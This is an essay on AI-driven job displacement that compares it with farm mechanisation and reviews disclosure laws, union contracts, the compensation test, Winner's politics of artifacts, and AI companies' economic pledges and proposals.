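| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | Bans superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pauses advanced development and creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September 2026; not law | None |

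Legislators have had most success with reporting requirements, but these have so far produced little information. In the year or so since New York changed its form, no employer has cited AI in a notice. In the first eleven months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that American employers attributed to AI, or 21% of all cuts. It would be odd if none of these were in New York, so employers are probably not using the checkbox. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Some employers may also blame AI in public for cuts they would have made anyway.

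California's version defines the cause more carefully but keeps the existing size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's summary. Only workplaces that have employed at least 75 people must file notices, and a company that stops recruiting juniors would not file one. So far AI has mainly affected hiring, so the state's study may be more useful than the notices. The study is still weaker than the one proposed in 1977, which would have come before the state spent the money, whereas nothing in California's law depends on what the new study finds.

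Fewer officeholders support the levy. Amodei's suggestion is striking because it came from someone who would pay the tax, but a 3% rate would provide little for each displaced worker. On a hypothetical $100 billion of revenue, it would raise $3 billion. Shared among a million displaced workers, that is $3,000 each, or a little over two weeks' pay at $33 an hour, the average for exposed jobs in 2022. The tomato fund would have been easier to finance, because the industry was large compared with the number of workers it displaced.

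California's limits on replacing teachers go further than anything the farm workers won there. Other laws the governor signed in September protect jobs less directly. One requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, which creates some demand for call-centre staff but does not protect any individual's job. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but employers may still replace a worker with AI if a person makes the decision.

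Union contracts set the firmest limits on automation in private industry. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. The three-year contract that followed barred studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and made studios tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. It did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which runs to September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and requires extra jobs when ports add some semi-automated cranes.

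The Sanders–Casar bill is the most drastic measure in the table but has the least to do with jobs. It would slow the replacement of workers by AI only as a side effect of preventing more capable systems. Reason objects that the bill's list of forbidden traits would cover systems already in use.

### What the farm record predicts

Farm workers were late to organise against mechanisation. Machines were picking a third of California's cotton by 1950 and 97% by 1964, in a harvest that had employed some 100,000 people, according to The Nation. The United Farm Workers did not commit to an all-out campaign on mechanisation until its August 1977 convention, seven years after machines had taken over the entire tomato harvest.

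AI has already departed from the farm pattern on this point. Unions in California quickly got laws passed while total employment in exposed occupations was still growing. The governor vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025 but signed SB 947 a year later, although the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it. But these unions represent people who have jobs, and applicants who never got one have no comparable group to represent them.

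The record also suggests that governments help owners before workers, as they did with cotton subsidies and the tomato harvester. This pattern seems to be continuing. Acevedo describes senators of both parties who want the federal farm bill to help farmers buy AI machinery. Workers get less support. In September 2024 the Department of Labor gave $90 million to 51 organisations that train migrant and seasonal farm workers, but the programme does not reach more than two-thirds of those in California. None of the laws in the table provides payments to displaced workers.

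Limits on machines have tended to last only where workers could stop production or make trouble that cost employers more than the machine saved. The 2023 writers' strike left studios short of scripts, and dockworkers can stop ships from being unloaded. The writers' and dockworkers' contracts also cover nearly all the large employers in their trades, so rivals cannot easily undercut those who accept the limits, as they could on California's farms.

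Few exposed occupations have that kind of leverage. If bookkeepers or call-centre staff went on strike, their employer could often move the work elsewhere or give more of it to AI, and the strike would be a reason to try. Teachers have instead used their unions' influence with the legislators who write the rules, and their employers are public bodies that cannot leave the state. Nurses are in a similar position, and their California union sponsored a law this year that keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. These cases slightly qualify the lesson from farming, because votes can substitute for a strike where the state employs the workers or licenses their work.

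### What could make AI different

The most important difference is speed, which could help workers or hurt them. Farm jobs disappeared over decades, so the people who lost them in any one year were few and easy to ignore. Sudden losses get more attention. Within weeks of the pandemic closing businesses in March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. If AI removed several million office jobs in a year or two, the people affected would include many who vote regularly and know how to lobby.

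On the other hand, a fast machine can outrun a campaign against it, as the electronic tomato sorter did in the late 1970s.

Like growers, AI companies can argue that slowing automation would benefit other countries, and international rivalry makes their argument stronger. Canners warned that tomato growing would move to Mexico if harvesting stayed expensive. President Trump resists slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. Voters give this concern less weight than he does, though Republicans give it more than Democrats. The argument applies much more to some measures than others. A pause in developing new models could let China catch up, but a rule about layoff notices could not. A tax on using AI at home would help China catch up only if it left developers with much less to invest.

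The AI industry has a lot of money to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, says companies spent millions of dollars trying to defeat California's bills. They lost that time, which is some evidence that money alone does not decide the outcome when the public is this suspicious.

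The AI industry is also less united than the growers were. Some heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, though out of concern for safety, not jobs. Workers could gain from an alliance with people who fear that AI threatens human survival, since a slower pace would give workers time to organise. The alliance might not last, because a developer could satisfy the safety campaigners with a thoroughly tested system that replaced just as many workers.

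Data centres may become a physical target for protest, as threshing machines were in 1830. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one built in their community and 24% were in favour. Opponents can use local votes and planning meetings instead of breaking machines. But they cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%) as their reasons, while supporters mostly hoped for jobs. A developer who loses in one county can also build in another.

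If job losses stay as gradual as they have been, the most likely result is more state disclosure laws, limits on AI in teaching, nursing and a few well-organised trades, and no federal levy or fund. A rise in unemployment of several points within a year or two would probably change that. Congress would then be more likely to pay everyone who had lost a job than only those replaced by AI, because New York's blank AI disclosure forms suggest that it is hard to tell which workers those are.

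## What would make AI labour automation legitimate

Winning a contract clause or a law against AI shows that workers have power, but it doesn't settle whether people who lose work to AI have good reason to accept the loss. The tomato harvester dispute produced four arguments on that question. The machine's defenders pointed to its total gain and warned that the crop would move to Mexico without it. Its critics replied that the public had paid for the research and that nobody had asked the workers.

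### Gains large enough to pay the losers

The compensation test dates from 1939, when the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a version. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but cost landlords money. Kaldor considered it a gain for the country if the winners could afford to compensate the landlords in full, and he thought whether they should do so was a political question. Hicks asked instead whether the losers could afford to pay the winners to give up the change.

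Suppose AI saves a firm $50,000 a year on bookkeeping, and the bookkeeper has to take a job that pays $30,000 less. The change passes the compensation test because the firm could make up the lost pay and still keep $20,000. It passes even if the firm pays nothing and leaves the bookkeeper $30,000 a year poorer. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is unnecessary when the winners pay, because nobody has lost, and unconvincing when they do not.

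In 1941 Hicks argued that if a country accepts every change in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, the gains and losses will tend to even out over time and nearly everyone will be better off. Farm mechanisation fits this fairly well over three generations, though the last people to pick cotton by hand died before the gains and losses evened out. But Hicks's argument depends on the losses falling on different people each time. If AI could do most jobs, people who live on wages would keep losing while people who own AI companies kept gaining.

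A more practical defence is that nobody can identify the losers. *Choices* observes that most of the people who lost by the harvester were never identified. With AI it is harder still, because firms have so far mainly cut back on hiring, and no one can say which graduates would have got the jobs. That is a good reason not to compensate workers one by one, but the money could go through unemployment insurance or an income paid to everyone. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects fast growth to provide the tax base for this. Passing the test therefore shows that the money would exist, but displaced workers have reason to accept the change only if the winners have to hand some of it over.

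### What the public put in

California's farm workers argued that taxpayers paid twice, first for the research and then to support the people it put out of work (The Nation). Bergland, then agriculture secretary, similarly thought it "impossible to justify the use of Federal funds" for machines that raised efficiency but displaced "willing workers", according to Vandermeer's *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict* (1981).

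Public grants also helped develop AI. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train their models, at a public university on a project funded by the US Air Force. But Google's researchers designed the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and companies pay for the computing for the largest models. Taxpayers covered about three-quarters of the cost of the University of California's mechanisation research, but their direct share of the cost of a new commercial model must be far smaller.

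The public's largest contribution to AI is probably its writing. In 2020 OpenAI published the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 60% was web pages collected by the non-profit Common Crawl, 22% was pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest was books and Wikipedia. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on this point when he introduced a bill in June 2026 to give Americans half of the biggest AI companies through a public fund. He said AI was "built on the foundation of human knowledge", including everyone's tweets and emails, Fortune (2026) reported.

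The claim based on grants applies only weakly to private companies. With hybrid corn, state experiment stations bred the best inbred lines at public expense, and seed companies crossed them and kept the profit, according to *Agricultural Research and the Penetration of Capital* (Lewontin, 1982). Most of the hybrid seed in the Corn Belt descended from one Missouri line and one Iowa line. Governments had published the results for anyone to use and attached no conditions. The California Court of Appeal reasoned similarly that Congress had not required the University of California to weigh who would benefit. A government that wants a say in what companies do with its research has to make that a condition of the grant.

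The claim based on writing is stronger, because the models could not exist without the text and few of its authors expected this use. The best objection is that people also learn from books without owing the authors a share of their wages. But a person who learns from a textbook becomes one competitor, while a model might do the work of the whole profession that wrote it. A harder problem is that this argument picks out the wrong people, because a successful novelist would have a large claim while a dispatcher who lost a job to AI but had never written anything online would have none. It also doesn't justify a public share of 50% rather than 5%. It supports a modest share for everyone better than it supports payments to displaced workers, and it doesn't give anyone a veto.

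Private money steered public research outside California too. Vandermeer counted about $260,000 of public money, including salaries, and $92,716 of private money for tomato mechanisation at Purdue University between 1969 and 1977. A storage-tank maker gave researchers there $83,910 to work on storing tomatoes in tanks. He argued that such gifts largely decided which questions scientists asked. Private money funds most commercial AI.

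### Bias without a plot

The political theorist Langdon Winner used the tomato harvester in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* to argue that a technology can favour some people over others without anyone intending it. Agricultural research had served large growers for so long that its successes regularly helped them and hurt small growers and pickers, although the university's engineers and breeders did not set out to ruin them. On this view, researchers cannot defend their work by saying that no one meant any harm.

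Lewontin, a geneticist, reached a similar conclusion from field studies of scientists at state experiment stations. Most came from farms or farm towns and sincerely wanted to help farmers. They responded to what farmers asked for, and farmers asked for what suited the companies that sold them chemicals and bought their crops. Almost nobody tried to improve the ordinary corn varieties that farmers could grow from saved seed.

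The union thought it had evidence of something more deliberate. In 1976 the university published a guide for growers on the state's new farm labour law. One of its sample questions was whether to "just mechanize and forget labor problems". The next year, a university extension class taught growers how to campaign against unions. Both came years after the tomato harvester had taken over, so they do not explain why the university built it, but they make the university's claim to neutrality harder to believe.

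Winner's best-known critic, Joerges, attacked a different example. Winner had written that Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, made the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from the beaches. Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) traced the story to two interviews in a 1974 biography. American parkways already excluded buses and lorries almost everywhere, and people could also reach that part of the island by ordinary roads and a railway. Joerges concluded that Moses could not build the social relations he wanted into his roads.

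This criticism does not undermine the harvester example, because the example does not depend on anyone's intentions. But Joerges also raises a broader point, made by other scholars, that an object's effects on people depend on its surroundings. The harvester, for example, was harder on small growers who had to buy one than on those whose canner leased them one. A levy for displaced workers would have changed its effects without any change to the machine.

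Scholars still use Winner's essay, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) apply it to social media algorithms. For AI and work, the bias Winner describes most likely comes from the market. The same model can help a bookkeeper or replace one, and the employer usually pays for it and decides which. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the staff they have instead of only cutting costs. That would counter the bias, but a company can drop the policy if customers who want to cut staff pay more.

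### A say for those affected

A university vice-president told the union that the university did not compensate losers. The union replied that people who had had no voice in mechanisation could hardly be called its losers. The university defended itself on the grounds of freedom of research, and later argued in court that having to design projects to benefit particular groups would paralyse academic freedom.

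Freedom of research is a strong defence of inquiry but a much weaker defence of selling a product. A drug company may study any compound it likes, but it needs permission to sell one. AI companies do research and sell products, and this freedom covers only the research.

Predicting the effects of automation is the more serious difficulty. The Collingridge dilemma is that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are unclear and hard to change once they are clear. Amodei uses it to explain why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure rules for AI safety. Forecasts of farm mechanisation were often poor, including the union's own.

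But some effects were predictable once a machine was ready. The research office of the California Assembly projected that the electronic tomato sorter would displace at least 7,500 workers in 1977, the first summer of wide use. The sorter eventually eliminated more jobs than that. This suggests asking workers when an employer is about to adopt a system, because its effects are roughly known by then and there is still time to negotiate. This timing would also avoid restricting research.

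Workers often know things that engineers need to know. For *A Tale of Two Valleys*, Sullivan (2025) interviewed lettuce workers in California's Salinas Valley, who are seldom asked about automation. One had watched a harvesting machine tear the romaine hearts it cut, and had to fix them by hand. An expert who promotes automation there told Sullivan that machines harvest none of the valley's head lettuce.

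Critics of giving workers a formal say fear that it would become a veto, which people with jobs would use against customers and against anyone who might be hired for new work. The union's 1977 bills avoided this by asking for a study and a fund. Deciding who counts as affected is harder. A call-centre worker in Manila can lose a job to a model built in San Francisco but has no vote or union in the United States. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page that accompanies Amodei's essay, promises to consult workers and unions about the company's policy proposals but does not offer them a say in what the company sells.

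### "If we do not, others will"

The canners warned that tomatoes would go to Mexico. Similarly, Sullivan reports that Salinas Valley growers and shippers are now looking at moving to Mexico, Peru and Chile.

The warning that a firm will lose business to rivals if it doesn't automate is usually right when the firm acts alone. Suppose ten rival firms each employ 100 clerks and one refuses to automate. Its costs stay high, it loses customers to the other nine, and its clerks lose their jobs a year or two later anyway. The Rust brothers faced the same problem with their cotton picker. A rule that covers all ten firms would save jobs, so competition is as much a reason to seek a common rule as to go ahead with automation.

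Rules can delay automation long enough to matter to workers, even if they cannot prevent it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue that technologies arrive when the knowledge for them exists, and that people can only hurry them along or wait for someone else to do it. The cotton picker partly supports them, since several inventors were working on one at the same time. But when machines took over depended a good deal on policy. Tomato growers waited to mechanise until Congress ended the bracero programme. A ten-year delay would cover most of the remaining career of a fifty-five-year-old worker.

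Agreeing on a common rule is harder between countries. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and denies them to rivals, and he credits existing export controls with much of America's lead. The Decoder gives its view of this in the title of its article, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

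If Amodei is right about the danger, it justifies building powerful models and guarding the chips, but it does not show how fast a democracy must let employers replace office workers. He proposes tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and he thinks both are worth some inefficiency. Sales to employers help pay for AI research, so a rule that cut those sales sharply would also slow the development of models, though a modest levy would not.

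The argument that somebody was bound to build the machine also doesn't excuse its builder from compensating the workers it displaces, since the builder collects the gain and can share it.

### What AI developers offer

Farm machinery makers mechanised one crop or task at a time, whereas OpenAI's 2018 charter says it wants to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic says it is "not seeking job displacement", but that some of it may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology, and Amodei sees a decent possibility of large and lasting job losses. By Winner's reasoning, the difference between the two companies' positions matters less than it seems, because a company that expects a harm and goes ahead is responsible for it even if it did not want it.

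The biggest sum on offer is the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their stock. The estimate in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) uses the latest private share price. Four weeks later, Canelakes (2026) put the pledge at $112 billion in *'Voluntary, revocable'* and warned that its value depends on the share price. In its filing to go public, the company calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. A million people working full-time at $33 an hour earn about $66 billion a year, so the pledge could replace their pay for between 14 and 20 months, but they would have no claim on it. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, according to *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026).

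OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, on the grounds that most new wealth will go to whoever owns the machines. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government between 1% and 5% of its stock to start the fund (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). At an illustrative valuation of $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $150 per American. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $6 annually.

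A public stake might not reach displaced workers. The government's income from its existing shareholdings has no set purpose, and an article in Fortune (2026) found no rule that would direct AI income to people harmed by AI. Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead.

Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, links OpenAI's paper to the company's plans to sell shares to the public. A self-interested offer can still be good, but a company that makes one to win goodwill has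 less reason to honour it once it no longer needs the goodwill.

Anthropic's economic proposals are more specific about who would get help. With unemployment around 5%, the company suggests training grants, wage insurance and incentives to keep staff. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and add support for the worst-hit industries. Beyond that, it expects the government to need new taxes and long-term income support. Anthropic says it is willing to help pay, and that voluntary action by companies is no substitute for government action.

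Both companies also fund research. Anthropic has committed $200 million to trials of economic policies and $150 million to early-career fellowships. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers grants of up to $100,000 and calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* sets out plans to help governments deliver such programmes better, which may prove useful because a fund has to find displaced workers before it can pay them.

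| Offer | Is it binding? | Who decides | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | No, the founders can revoke it | The founders | Causes they choose |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No, it is a proposal | Government, working with AI companies | Every citizen |
| Anthropic's economic framework | No, it is a proposal | Government | Mainly people who lose work, with more help as unemployment rises |
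| Anthropic's $350 million | Announced commitment | Anthropic | Researchers and people early in their careers |
| OpenAI's research grants | Pilot programme | OpenAI | Researchers |

None of these gives displaced workers anything to claim. Without waiting for Congress, a company could irrevocably transfer shares to an independent fund whose rules name displaced workers as the recipients.

### The case that no special consent is needed

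Cyrus McCormick did not ask harvest workers before he sold his reaper, and few people today think he should have. John Stuart Mill gave the general reason in *On Liberty* (1859). Anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, but society gives the losers no right to be spared unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Workers do not own the demand for their labour, and if English threshers had held a veto in 1800, they could have kept bread expensive for everyone else. Customers consent to a new technology when they buy it, and elected governments can regulate it whenever voters insist. OpenAI (2025) places AI in this tradition and uses the car as its precedent.

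This is a good argument, and it applies to most uses of AI. For example, automating invoicing requires no more consent than adopting the mechanical reaper did.

Mill's argument does not cover everything that happened on farms. Southern landlords broke their contracts when they evicted sharecroppers and kept the subsidy, and most of the evicted Black tenants could not vote. By Mill's standard those families had a right to object, so the failure to consult them is not a sound precedent.

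Mill also assumed that people who lose one contest can enter another. The English labourer could look for work in a mill town, and the farmer's son could take a factory job. Because employers still needed them, workers could strike as well as vote, and they used both to win pensions and unemployment insurance. If AI replaced labour in general, people who lost their jobs would have no others to move to, and they would lose the power to strike. They would have to rely on the vote and the goodwill of whoever owned the machines. Workers could therefore bargain over the gains much more easily before that point than after it.

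Nobody knows whether AI will go that far, but the models that do invoicing today are the forerunners of the ones that might. Congress could deal with the uncertainty by passing a law now under which payments start only if losses reach a set level. The law would cost little if the optimists are right. Anthropic's three levels of unemployment would suit it, although unemployment alone is a poor trigger when the first sign of harm is that firms hire fewer young people. Anthropic also suggests watching wages, the share of people in the workforce and labour's share of national income. A later Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, whereas a company's founders could change course in private.

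Money would not satisfy everyone. Amodei thinks people's need for meaning and purpose is ultimately more important than their income, and that society has to work out how to meet it. If he is right, it is odd to let a few companies and their customers decide how soon society has to work this out.
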